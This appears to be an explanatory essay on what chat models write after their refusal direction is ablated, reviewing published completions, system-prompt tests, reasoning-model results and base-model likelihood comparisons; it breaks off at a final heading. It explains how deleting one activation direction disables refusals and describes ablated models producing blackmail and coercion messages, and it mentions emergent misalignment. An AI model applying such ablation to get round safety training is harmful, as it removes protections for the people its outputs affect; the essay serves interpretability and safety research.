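# How language models write harmful answers after the refusal direction is removed

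## Removing the refusal direction, and three kinds of text that could follow

Developers train chat models, which are language models that answer users in conversation, to refuse some requests. A user who asks for a threatening letter or help with a fraud usually gets a short apology and perhaps an offer of help with something else. In 2024, researchers showed that refusal in many openly released chat models depends on one direction in the space of the model's internal activations, and that deleting this direction largely stops the refusals, so the models answer instead.

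After the refusal direction is removed, a model can write harmful answers in different registers. A text's register is its manner as distinct from its content, including its tone and layout, how much it hedges, how it addresses the reader, and its stance towards them. Harmful advice can sound like a courteous assistant, a page from a web forum, or someone who enjoys the prospect of the damage. The register a model uses is evidence about what the direction was doing, since different accounts of refusal predict different registers.

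### Base models and chat models

Every chat model starts as a base model, which developers train only to continue text. In this phase, called pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. The comparison correctly describes the model's only task, but it understates the skill involved, because predicting a dialogue well requires some grasp of the people in it.

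A base model therefore does not answer questions by default. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a base model is likely to follow a question with another question, presumably because questions in documents often come in lists. They also note that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Models learn to refuse in later training.

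That later training, called post-training, uses dialogues between a user and an assistant. Developers adjust the model so that the assistant's replies become more helpful, more accurate and less often harmful. The result is a chat model, which receives each message inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model is still continuing a text, but the text is now a transcript in which the assistant's reply comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore distinguishes the model from the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes. We can discuss the Assistant's manners and motives much as we would those of a character in a novel, without claiming that the network has any.

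The distinction between base and chat models is less sharp than this suggests. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model will already act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript in which an assistant has been helpful so far, because the most likely continuation is another helpful reply. An assistant's tone therefore doesn't prove that a model has been post-trained, which makes it harder to infer a model's inner state from its prose.

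### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers widely suppose that many concepts correspond to directions in that space, and that the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

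To find the refusal direction, researchers subtract the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones and keep the direction of the resulting vector. All the requests are instructions, written in similar grammar and placed inside the same template. The subtraction tends to cancel these and other shared features, leaving the average difference between harmful and harmless requests.

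Directional ablation deletes the component of every activation that lies along a chosen direction. Write x for an activation and r for the direction, scaled to length 1. The new activation is

x' = x − r(r·x)

where r·x, the dot product, measures how far x reaches along r. Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Suppose the difference of averages is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Let x = (2, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of x along r is (1.2, 1.6), and taking it away leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of x' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Nothing is left along the deleted direction.

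The effect of ablation on register is not obvious in advance. In the same example, suppose that a second feature, such as politeness, lies along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to r. Its reading is 1 both before and after ablation. If politeness instead lies along (1, 0), partly in line with r, its reading falls from 2 to 0.8, and the model loses some of its politeness along with its refusals. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so it has plenty of room for features that barely overlap. Experiments are needed to find out whether the features behind an assistant's manner overlap with the refusal direction, because the answer doesn't follow from the definition of ablation.

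"Refusal direction" describes what the direction does when someone removes or adds it. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning remains unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that people have a word for. If it stands for harm, an ablated model (a chat model without its refusal direction) might comply because it no longer recognizes harmful requests as harmful, rather than recognizing the harm and complying anyway, and it could write the same cheerful reply in either case.

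### The result of 2024, and what its scores measure

The team first looked for a circuit, a set of components inside the model that together produce refusals, but found only rough outlines of one. Their forum post announcing the result, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), describes the simpler hypothesis they tried next. Many kinds of harmful request might all pass through one intermediate feature, which puts the model in a "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

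Removing the direction reduced refusals, and adding it caused them, in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To test removal, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from a public test set that covers subjects such as fraud, harassment and disinformation. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share of outputs that a classifier judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The results are strong evidence that such a direction exists, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warn that the finding may not carry over to larger or proprietary ones.

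Neither number measures register. The refusal score is based on string matching, so an output counts as a refusal if it contains, anywhere and in any capitalisation, one of a dozen stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot". This takes little compute and catches formulaic refusals well, but it does not distinguish the model's own voice from that of a character. If a user asks for a letter and its fictional author writes "I'm sorry", the output counts as a refusal.

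The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. It receives the request and the answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe according to a list of categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Because these categories concern content rather than tone, it would most likely label a threatening letter unsafe whether the letter followed an anxious warning or a gleeful introduction.

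Arditi and colleagues scored responses separately for refusal phrases and harmful content because each score fails in a different way, and the two sometimes disagree. An ablated Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. The response contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. An ablated Gemma 7B received the same pair of scores for a weapon tutorial whose contents Arditi and colleagues class as harmless. An ablated Qwen 72B wrote a standard refusal sentence, in which it called itself an AI language model, and then outlined what the user wanted anyway. That output counts as both a refusal and unsafe. These are three quite different ways of responding to a user, which the scores alone don't show. The last is especially odd because the model still produced the wording of a refusal, but did not actually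 refuse.

Of 100 Llama-3 8B outputs after ablation, the classifier rated 15 safe and only one contained a refusal phrase, so at least 14 were safe without containing any such phrase. These could be polite corrections like the one about the flat Earth, useless answers, or continuations of the kind a base model writes. An output that only followed a harmful request with a further question, for example, would probably score as no refusal and no harm. The 85 unsafe outputs are no easier to sort, since harmful content can be written in any voice. The researchers also disabled refusal in another copy of Llama-3 8B by training it on harmful answers that a different chat model had written. That copy scored 0.00 for refusal and 0.08 for safety, close to the ablated model's scores, but these figures don't show whether the two models wrote alike.

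### Three registers and their markers

To learn what voice a model writes in, researchers have to read its outputs with some idea beforehand of how to tell one voice from another.

The most familiar possibility is assistant text, which addresses the user directly, opens with a phrase such as "Here is...", uses numbered lists and bold headings, and ends by offering more help. Chat models sometimes write this way even when asked only to complete an unfinished sentence. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found that the models sometimes treated the fragment as a message from someone and commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted. Refusals use the same register. An unmodified Llama-3 that declines a request often closes by asking whether it can help with something else. Since the register appears in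 both compliance and refusal, it could in principle outlast the loss of either. One would expect it to do so if refusal is a separable control on an otherwise intact assistant, which is roughly what the bottleneck hypothesis suggests. In a passing remark consistent with this, Arditi and colleagues say that preliminary experiments suggest no change in the model's chat personality outside refusal.

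A base model treats the prompt as the start of a document and continues it instead of replying. Cheng and colleagues give harmless examples from a single prompt, which asks for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, an overworked student. The base version of Llama-3.1 8B added another question about what Clara should do. Gemma-3 12B continued in the voice of the person who set the exercise, promising partial credit for good ideas. Qwen3 8B produced an unrelated line about enticing donors. None of the three gave Clara any advice. When a coding prompt ended with the symbol that closes a block of code, base models frequently wrote nothing, probably because that symbol often marks the end of a document. Further questions, exam instructions and empty outputs are therefore signs of base-model text.

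A statistical marker could also help show whether an ablated model has slipped back towards its base, though it is harder to use. Base models spread probability over more possible next tokens than chat models do. Cheng and colleagues estimate a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. For Gemma-3 12B writing stories, their estimate is about 12 in the base model and about 2 in the chat model. An ablated model that had slipped back should show some of that spread. However, estimating the branching factor takes many samples per prompt, and Arditi and colleagues generated one output per prompt, always choosing the most probable token, so it can't be estimated from their published completions.

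Someone who thinks chat training, including refusal, is a thin layer over the base model would expect disabling refusal to produce base-model text. A footnote in the forum post takes a similar view, saying that fine-tuning seems to nudge existing circuitry rather than build new circuits. Even if that is right, removing one direction would not necessarily undo all of chat training. If the model responded to a harmful request with a list of further requests, that would be strong evidence of a return to the base model. A helpful-sounding answer is weaker evidence against such a return, because the ablated model still receives its prompt inside the chat template, and a base model can also sound like an assistant when the prompt is a transcript.

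The remaining possibility is a malicious persona, a character that shows ill will or recommends harm without being asked. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with deliberate security holes, can produce one that talks of harming humans or taking over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, and Marks and colleagues explain it as a change in the character that the model is playing. Ablation might have a similar result if refusal is a trait of the assistant's character, because removing the trait would leave a different and presumably nastier character.

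This outcome requires malice that the user did not ask for. A model that writes a phishing email on request, in a cheerful and obliging tone, has done something harmful but has not shown this kind of malice. Contempt for the user would count, as would suggesting that the user go further than planned, or recommending harm in reply to a question about dinner. Harmless prompts are a better place to look for such behavior than most test sets of harmful requests, because those requests already ask for the harm and leave little for a malicious character to add.

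A single output can also mix the three kinds of text. It might open like an assistant's reply and drift into a continued document after a few paragraphs, or keep the assistant's lists and offers of help while the advice grows crueller than the request called for. It is therefore safer to record which markers each output has than to assign each output to one kind.

### The letter and the words around it

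Suppose a user asks an ablated model for a threatening letter, and the model writes one that is hostile to its victim, sets a deadline and promises consequences. A reader who saw the letter but not the request might well conclude that the model had turned malicious.

The menace in a threatening letter written on request is not evidence about the Assistant's own voice, because the request dictated the letter's voice. A letter that did not threaten would fail the task. Unmodified chat models also readily write villains' speeches for novels, and no one supposes that the villain has taken over. In the terms that Marks and colleagues use, the letter involves one character inside another. The model writes the Assistant's lines, and the Assistant writes the threats as lines for the letter's sender.

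The requested text is the letter, article or script that the user asked for. The framing text is what the model writes around it in its own name, such as an opening line, a warning, a comment on the result, or an offer to adjust the tone. Markers of register are fairly reliable in the framing text. If a menacing letter follows a line such as "Here is the letter you asked for", the model is writing as an assistant, however unpleasant the letter's speaker is. Arditi and colleagues print a completion of this form. If the model adds an unrequested remark hoping that the victim suffers, that is a sign of a malicious persona. If a second letter-writing exercise follows the letter, the model has probably gone back to continuing documents.

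Many outputs have no framing text. For example, a model asked for an article may begin with the headline and stop at the last paragraph. This is compatible with both a return to the base model and an intact assistant, because unmodified chat models can do the same. In the examples from Arditi and colleagues, an unmodified Gemma 7B asked for a persuasive essay on lowering the voting age opened directly with a title. A long answer may also lack a closing offer of help only because the researchers capped each answer at 512 tokens, a few hundred words.

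Requests for advice are more informative because when a user asks how or why, the model writes the whole answer in its own voice rather than a character's. The division is not always clear, however. If a user asks for a firm letter of complaint and the model writes one full of threats, the threats are part of the requested text, but the user didn't ask for them. To judge such a case, one has to compare the letter with the request, and ideally with what the unmodified model writes for a milder request of the same kind.

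## What the published completions look like

Arditi and colleagues print 13 completions from ablated models. Seven respond to harmful requests, and the other six come from checks on what else ablation might have changed. Of the seven, four come from Llama-3 70B and one each from Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 72B. None of the seven come from the Yi or Llama-2 families, which make up five of the 13 models in the study.

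The researchers chose these seven samples as illustrations, three of them because their refusal and safety scores are hard to interpret. The samples can therefore show that a register occurs after ablation, but not how often.

### Answers that deliver the requested text

Two of the Llama-3 70B answers begin by introducing the requested message to the user. Asked for a blackmail message, the ablated model writes "Here is a blackmail message:" and then gives the message in quotation marks. Asked for a message to coerce a secretary, it begins "Here's a message that might persuade your secretary" and restates the rest of the request. These openings closely match the way an unmodified Llama-3 8B begins harmless answers, such as "Here are 5 foods that are native to Mexico". Neither opening contains a warning or any sign of relish.

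The second answer is milder in tone than its request. The user wrote "coerce", but the answer's framing line uses "persuade", and the message itself is chatty and full of compliments. The mildness may be left over from an assistant's usual tact, or the model may just be doing the task well, since people often disguise coercion as friendliness.

The other two Llama-3 answers that deliver a requested text have no framing line. One, a defamatory article from the 8B model, starts with a tabloid headline in capitals. The other, a blog post praising stalking, starts with a bold title and includes breezy rhetorical questions. Both texts use the voice their request called for, so they are weak evidence about the model's own voice.

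The article, the blackmail message and the message to the secretary all leave blanks in square brackets for names. An assistant drafting a text for someone else to complete would leave such blanks, but web pages that offer sample letters have them too, so they are only slight evidence for an assistant.

None of the four answers ends by offering more help, although the excerpts of the article and the blog post break off before the end. Arditi and colleagues also print the unmodified models' refusals of the same requests, and three of the four refusals close by asking whether the model can help with something else. When the unmodified Llama-3 8B answers a harmless request for a one-sentence business summary, it writes the sentence and stops. In these samples the closing offer appears only in refusals, so it would disappear along with refusal even if ablation changed nothing else about the model's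 manner.

### Corrections, empty tutorials and half-refusals

The flat-Earth answer from Llama-3 70B reads as assistant text throughout. After its cheerful opening, the model writes "I must correct you" and lists its evidence under numbered, bold headings. At least in this case, the model still corrected a false premise after losing refusal, though one might expect an ablated model to agree to everything.

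Gemma 7B's answer is harder to classify because it has the format of a how-to guide but the text is harmless. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the ablated model writes a title in bold, a list of materials, numbered instructions and a set of tips, with no greeting or warning. Some of the tips explain how to make the result more colorful or fragrant, which would suit a bath bomb better than a weapon.

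The tutorial's form doesn't show whether the ablated model is writing like an assistant or like a how-to website, because both use that form. Comparing it with the unmodified Gemma 7B helps only a little. The paper prints four harmless answers from the unmodified model. Three begin with "Sure, here", and the fourth, an essay, begins with its title. The ablated model's tutorial resembles the essay, so it could still be in either style.

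Qwen 72B received a request for a script for breaking into a laboratory facility. Its answer begins "As an AI language model, I cannot provide scripts", continues with "However, I can provide a general outline", and then gives a numbered list of stages. The model refuses only the script format and supplies an outline instead.

Chat models often refuse this way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which codes how 16 models word their refusals, distinguishes offering an alternative from carrying one out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried one out in 67% of its coded refusals and only offered one in 13%. The ablated Qwen's answer resembles a refusal that carries out an alternative, except that the alternative is itself harmful. Ablation may have left part of the polite refusal routine in place but stopped it from serving its purpose. Alternatively, "As an AI language model" may be a habitual opening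 with little influence on what follows. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the answer is in an assistant's register either way.

### Three checks on Llama-3 8B

The researchers also looked at how ablation affected Llama-3 8B on harmless requests. They first tested whether it had merely stopped the model from producing stock refusal phrases. When asked how to make a bomb, the unmodified model refused with the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", plus a few more words. When the researchers told the ablated model to say that sentence, it did so exactly. They concluded that ablation works at a higher conceptual level than suppressing particular words.

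The unmodified model was also told only to repeat the phrase. It did so, but then added, "Can I help you with something else?" as though it had actually refused something. The ablated model stopped at the end of the phrase. This fits the pattern in the longer answers, where the closing offer appears only when the model refuses.

The second check used harmless instructions drawn at random from a public dataset, and the paper prints three pairs of answers. The two models' printed lists of Mexican foods are identical. Their explanations of two kinds of software have the same opening and bold headings but differ in a few phrases. Their business summaries are about the same eyewear company and begin identically, but one ends with the size of its customer base and the other with its valuation. Arditi and colleagues describe the answers as indistinguishable and often exactly the same.

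The researchers always took the most probable next token, so a long identical passage means that the same token was most probable for both models at every step. The probabilities themselves can still differ a good deal without changing the text. The three prompts are also very uncontroversial, and the two models gave visibly different answers to a conspiracy-minded question from another test.

In the third check, the researchers listed five requests and asked both models which they should accept and which they should reject. Two were harmless (a story about a detective and a list of sights in Paris), and three were of the kind that the unmodified model refuses. Both models classified the two harmless requests as ones to accept and the other three as ones to reject, although the ablated model would probably have complied with all five.

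The explanations differ much more than the verdicts. The unmodified model writes that explicit content is outside its purpose, that a request about making a weapon is illegal and dangerous, and that hate speech goes against its values. The ablated model opens with "What a delightful set of queries!" and its reasons concern the type of request more than the harm. It would reject the weapon question for being factual rather than creative, although it has just accepted the question about Paris for being factual. It would reject a violent manifesto on the grounds that it can't produce opinions. Only its reason for rejecting the explicit story, that such content may not suit all audiences, is close to a concern about harm.

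The cheerful opening is probably automatic rather than a sign of delight in a list that includes a racist manifesto, because similar exclamations are common in Llama-3's ordinary style and the model goes on to reject the manifesto. The model seems to have kept its list of forbidden topics but lost most of its account of why they are forbidden. This would make sense if the deleted direction represented something like "harm", but the evidence is one answer to one question, and language models often explain themselves badly.

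Based on these checks, the researchers say that ablation doesn't change the model's "chat personality or behavior outside of refusal". They say this while discussing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One hypothesis is that some jailbreaks work by changing the assistant's persona, and the researchers suggest that ablation doesn't work this way. They call their experiments "preliminary", and the printed evidence is limited to five completions from one model with eight billion parameters. The completions also support the claim better for harmless requests than for the question about refusal, where both the tone and the reasoning changed.

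### What happens when a system prompt asks for safety

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Following the developer's instructions is part of an assistant's role, so system prompts offer another way to test whether an ablated model still acts as an assistant. Arditi and colleagues tested six ablated models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt. They used a classifier to judge whether each answer did what the request asked.

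| Ablated model | Complied with default system prompt | Complied without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default prompt describes the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and instructs it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Including this prompt cut the 7B model's harmful answers from about 127 to about 36. Qwen's default prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant". Adding it made little difference to the 7B and 72B models, while the 14B model's compliance rose when it was added.

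The Llama-2 result seems at first to show that the model still follows its role as an assistant. The ablation was the same in both conditions, and only the preceding text differed. For that text to reduce harmful answers, the model has to connect a general phrase such as "harmful, unethical" with the particular request. Ablated Llama-2 must therefore retain some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, at least when the prompt calls for it.

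But a base model could behave the same way, since a careful reply is the most likely continuation of a transcript that opens by describing a careful assistant. The safety prompt may also restore some refusal through parts of the activations that the ablation doesn't change, in which case its effect would be weak evidence about the model's role.

The researchers first thought that Llama-2 and Qwen behaved differently because their system prompts differed, so they gave Llama-2's safety prompt to the ablated Qwen models. Compliance with harmful requests fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They then tried 12 system prompts on the 7B model from each family, including one that asked the model to imagine being an ethical advisor with centuries of experience. Compliance averaged 30.0% for Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points,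 and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Ablated Qwen would not count as an assistant if the test were obeying a safety prompt, but in the one harmful answer that the paper prints from a Qwen model, the model introduces itself as an AI language model.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 models may respond more to system-level instructions than other families do, particularly on safety, and they say that a more systematic study is needed. They do not print any of the answers that Llama-2 gave under its safety prompt. About 77% of the 7B model's answers did not count as compliance, and these could be courteous refusals, corrections, vague generalities or nonsense. Courteous refusals would be good evidence that the role had survived, but nonsense would not show whether it had. A cleaner test would give an ablated model a harmless instruction about its role, such as to answer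 as a ship's captain, and check whether the instruction affected its manner.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports how often models complied with borderline requests under different persona instructions. Ablation raised compliance from 75% to 100% in OLMo, from 90% to 100% in Qwen and from 70% to 95% in Llama. In OLMo, the differences between personas shrank towards zero. This seems to be the opposite of the Llama-2 result, since persona instructions no longer affected whether the model complied. However, when a model complies every time, its compliance rate can't differ between personas. The measure also doesn't show whether the answers still sounded like the assigned persona.

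The requests that ablated models still decline are better evidence that part of the role survives. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a safety-derived direction was ablated, refusals on safety tests collapsed, but models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety, including requests that lack necessary information and requests that treat the model as a human being. Recognizing that it is not a human being is part of the assistant's character, so this direction evidently doesn't control all of that character.

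### Reasoning models after ablation

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives readers more text to examine, including some that isn't addressed to the user. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal directions in four open reasoning models. Their paper, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, prints five pairs of transcripts from before and after the ablation. Two of the models are small ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate the outputs of its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The others are Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

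In the two DeepSeek models, ablation changes how the reasoning treats the request. Both unmodified models begin "Okay, so I came across this question" and treat it as someone else's. Their reasoning then includes comments on how worrying the question is and speculation about why anyone would ask it. After ablation, both begin "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out", as if the question were their own, and no longer mention anyone asking it. Both versions are informal, with plenty of "Hmm" and "Let me think".

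The ablated reasoning reads like an amateur idly thinking through a problem, not like someone malicious. On a request about an attack on an aircraft, it mentions films, keeps running into objections and concludes that the attack is almost impossible. On a request about joining an extremist group, it includes an admission of limited knowledge about such groups and mentions the legal and moral risks. The reasoning lacks a helpful assistant's courtesy in both cases, which is to be expected because reasoning text isn't addressed to anyone.

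Even without ablation, the DeepSeek model based on Llama sometimes reasons about harmful requests in the same first-person way, and it is more likely to comply when it does. The researchers took opening sentences from its reasoning, had the model continue from each one 15 times, and scored the final answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. On a request about identity theft, answers averaged 0.98 after an opening that presented the matter as the writer's own puzzle and 0.00 after one that reported someone else's question. The pattern has exceptions, since another first-person opening for the same request averaged 0.18. Still, the results show that the style of the reasoning, specifically whether it acknowledges a user, can help determine whether this model refuses.

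Before ablation, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning is curt. It identifies the request as disallowed under policy and concludes that the model must refuse, and a one-sentence apology follows. After ablation, the reasoning is much longer and hesitant, and it reads as a search for an acceptable version of the request. On a request for help setting up an illegal drug laboratory, it suggests that the user might be a scientist or an entrepreneur and notes a need to "be careful about legalities". On a request about poisoning pets, it raises the possibility that the user wants creative writing.

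The ablated Qwen3-8B comes closest to discussing its role directly when asked for a guide to blackmail. It writes in its reasoning that blackmail is illegal in some places and that the user may not know this. It still refers to the assistant's role, but now as a reason to comply, writing that "the assistant's role is to provide information, not necessarily to advise". It then settles on an answer with disclaimers.

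The answers that follow look much like ordinary assistant text, with numbered steps, bold headings and, in one GPT-OSS answer, a table. Most also contain warnings, though the harmful Llama-3 answers do not. Qwen3-8B's answer begins with an "Important Note" about the law and labels its guide hypothetical and not recommended. GPT-OSS-20B's answer about pets opens with a note that the ideas are for fiction and refers anyone with a real concern to a vet. The answer from the DeepSeek model based on Qwen includes the usual consumer warning about scams in its advice to the would-be extremist. Yamaguchi and colleagues label the ablated models "toxified", and the content justifies the word, but none of the five printed answers gloats, threatens the user or urges them to go further.

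The warnings may be a convention of the genre rather than a sign that the models still recognize the harm and comply anyway. The reasoning does mention illegality, but a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its answer, as Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge. In a self-published study, Farzulla (2025) counted disclaimers in responses from nine model architectures to 215 prompts. They appeared in 77.8% of responses to prompts about finance, 50.8% for information security and 30.4% for violence. Violence had the lowest rate in both ablated and control models, which would be surprising if warnings came mainly from a judgment of harm. Professional writing about money is full of disclaimers, and the models have probably learned to put them where human writers do.

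Ablation is also less precise in these models. On 24 prompts that all four had refused, average compliance after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and on which part of the text the researchers used to find the direction. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms, whereas Arditi and colleagues found an average drop of less than 1% on most of their benchmarks. Some reasoning got stuck in endless loops or turned into gibberish. In the worst case, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish its reasoning about 40% of the time, up from 2.4% before ablation. Loops and gibberish are signs of damage rather than a return to base-model text, and they belong to none of the three registers.

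Yamaguchi and colleagues offer some reasons for the difference. An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and complying by the time it begins its answer, but a reasoning model can do so at any point in a long passage of working. The direction they found just before the reasoning also has little in common with the one they found within it, which suggests that several directions contribute to refusal. Deleting one leaves the others in place, which may partly explain why the answers hesitate and hedge so much after ablation.

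The five printed answers show how the ablated models write when ablation succeeds. All five scored between 0.92 and 1.00 for compliance, well above most of the averages, so they are not typical of the models' output. The score doesn't measure tone because, under its rubric, the judge disregards disclaimers except in creative writing. For example, Qwen3-8B's guide received 0.99 despite being heavily qualified.

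### The missing study of tone

A brief search of the literature to October 2026 found no study that systematically scores the tone of ablated models' harmful answers, although one may exist. Several studies use ablated models but measure something else. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares 20 systems in their original and ablated forms on 100 prompts, but sorts the responses only into refusals and non-refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looks for side effects of permanent ablation (which hobbyists call "abliteration") in 21,600 predictions about whether stocks would rise or fall, and these contain hardly any prose to judge.

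The lack of such a study matters because everyone who has described these completions knew which model wrote them. Neither Arditi and colleagues nor Yamaguchi and colleagues report a blind rating, in which judges would assess the register of texts from ablated and unmodified models without knowing which was which. A reader who knows that a text comes from an ablated model can easily find "What a delightful set of queries!" sinister, and might pass over the same line from an unmodified one. Raters would also need longer answers than the 2024 transcripts provide, since a 512-token limit can hide a later change in register. They would need several samples per prompt as well, because an answer built from the most probable tokens shows only one of the model's possible replies.

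*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) provides the closest thing to a ready-made measure. It scores the register of refusals in Gemma-2-9B by counting matches per 100 tokens against two lists, one with 22 patterns related to danger and illegality and one with 17 that a model uses when it talks about itself, such as "as an AI". The score is easy to compute and repeatable, and it doesn't need a judge whose knowledge might bias the result. However, it would not transfer directly to harmful answers. Some of the patterns, such as "I cannot provide", rarely occur in an answer that complies, and a threatening letter could match "dangerous" or "illegal" many times because its fictional sender uses those words. Adapting the lists would first require separating the framing text from the requested text, and answers such as Gemma's tutorial have no framing text to score.

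## Likelihood tests for a return to base-model text

A word list can detect only the signs of an assistant that its compilers thought of. A language model can also measure style, because it assigns a probability to every token of any text, whoever wrote it. Text in the model's usual style gets higher probabilities than text in an unfamiliar style. Researchers can therefore use these probabilities, rather than a reader's judgment, to test whether an ablated model has moved towards its base model.

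### Why chat training might be a thin layer

The best reason to expect a return to base-model text is evidence that chat training changes models rather little. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama-2 respond to 1,000 prompts. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of base and chat models gave similar results.

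The tokens outside the top three mostly affected style. Chat training had raised the probability of words that open a reply politely or introduce a list, such as "Thank" and "Here", and words that begin a refusal or a caution, such as "sorry" and "However". The facts came from the base model. In an answer about a breed of dog, for example, the base model's first choices already included the breed's name and most of the details about its size. Lin and colleagues also gave base models a system prompt and three sample answers in a polite, well-organised style. Without further training, strong base models matched or beat some chat models on the researchers' own evaluation.

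The change made by training seems even shallower for refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2 7B's chat version began 96.1% of its responses to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had received no safety training, start its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can produce a model that does well on such tests by changing only how its responses begin.

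Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers that a third model had written. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

These findings support the thin-layer view. The tokens that express the assistant's courtesy and its refusals are among the few that chat training changes, and both behaviors are most prominent at the start of a response. If one thin layer produces both, an intervention that removes refusal could plausibly remove the courtesy too, and the model would then answer as the base model does.

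This argument has two weak points. First, the 77.7% figure describes a base model that is given the chat model's text and only has to predict the next word. Generating its own text, the base model might have begun quite differently and never reached the sentence on which the two agree. Second, a small change could still consist of many separate habits, and deleting one direction could remove the habit of refusing but leave the habit of writing "Here is".

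### What later work has added

The models in both papers are now old, but *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the count on models trained for mathematics and reasoning and got a similar result. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's first choice and 5.5% fell outside its top three. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, changed even less. But a count of tokens doesn't measure their importance, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning abilities may not be as superficial as the earlier findings suggest.

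*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the concentration on early tokens. When training raises the score of a desired token, the push is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. A token at 98% gets a push of 0.02, while one at 5% gets 0.95. The base model is unlikely to begin a refusal but can predict much of the rest once it has begun, so most of the learning happens at the beginning of the refusal.

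Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support a moderate version of this mechanism. For 256 harmful requests, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, they recorded the probability that base Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B gave to each next token in the responses. In both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. They treat probabilities around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, which can usually continue in several ways. At 0.5, though, the push from training is still about half its maximum, so the mechanism would weaken the training of later tokens but not prevent it.

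Other work confirms that safety training can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of harmful answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a newer training scheme. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found is therefore partly a result of how developers trained models at the time.

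*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined which tokens the base model still favours more than the chat model does. In harmful contexts, there were about 45 such tokens at the first few positions and about 35 after position 15. Most were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens. This matters for register because it suggests that base and chat models keep differing in layout well after the opening. However, the comparison pairs the base version of Llama-3.1 with the chat version of Llama-3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

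A chat model's activations may also track harm without changing what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the activations there. The longer the harmful answer had run, the more clearly those activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The chat and base models can therefore produce similar next words even when their internal representations differ.

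### What a return to the base model would do to the losses

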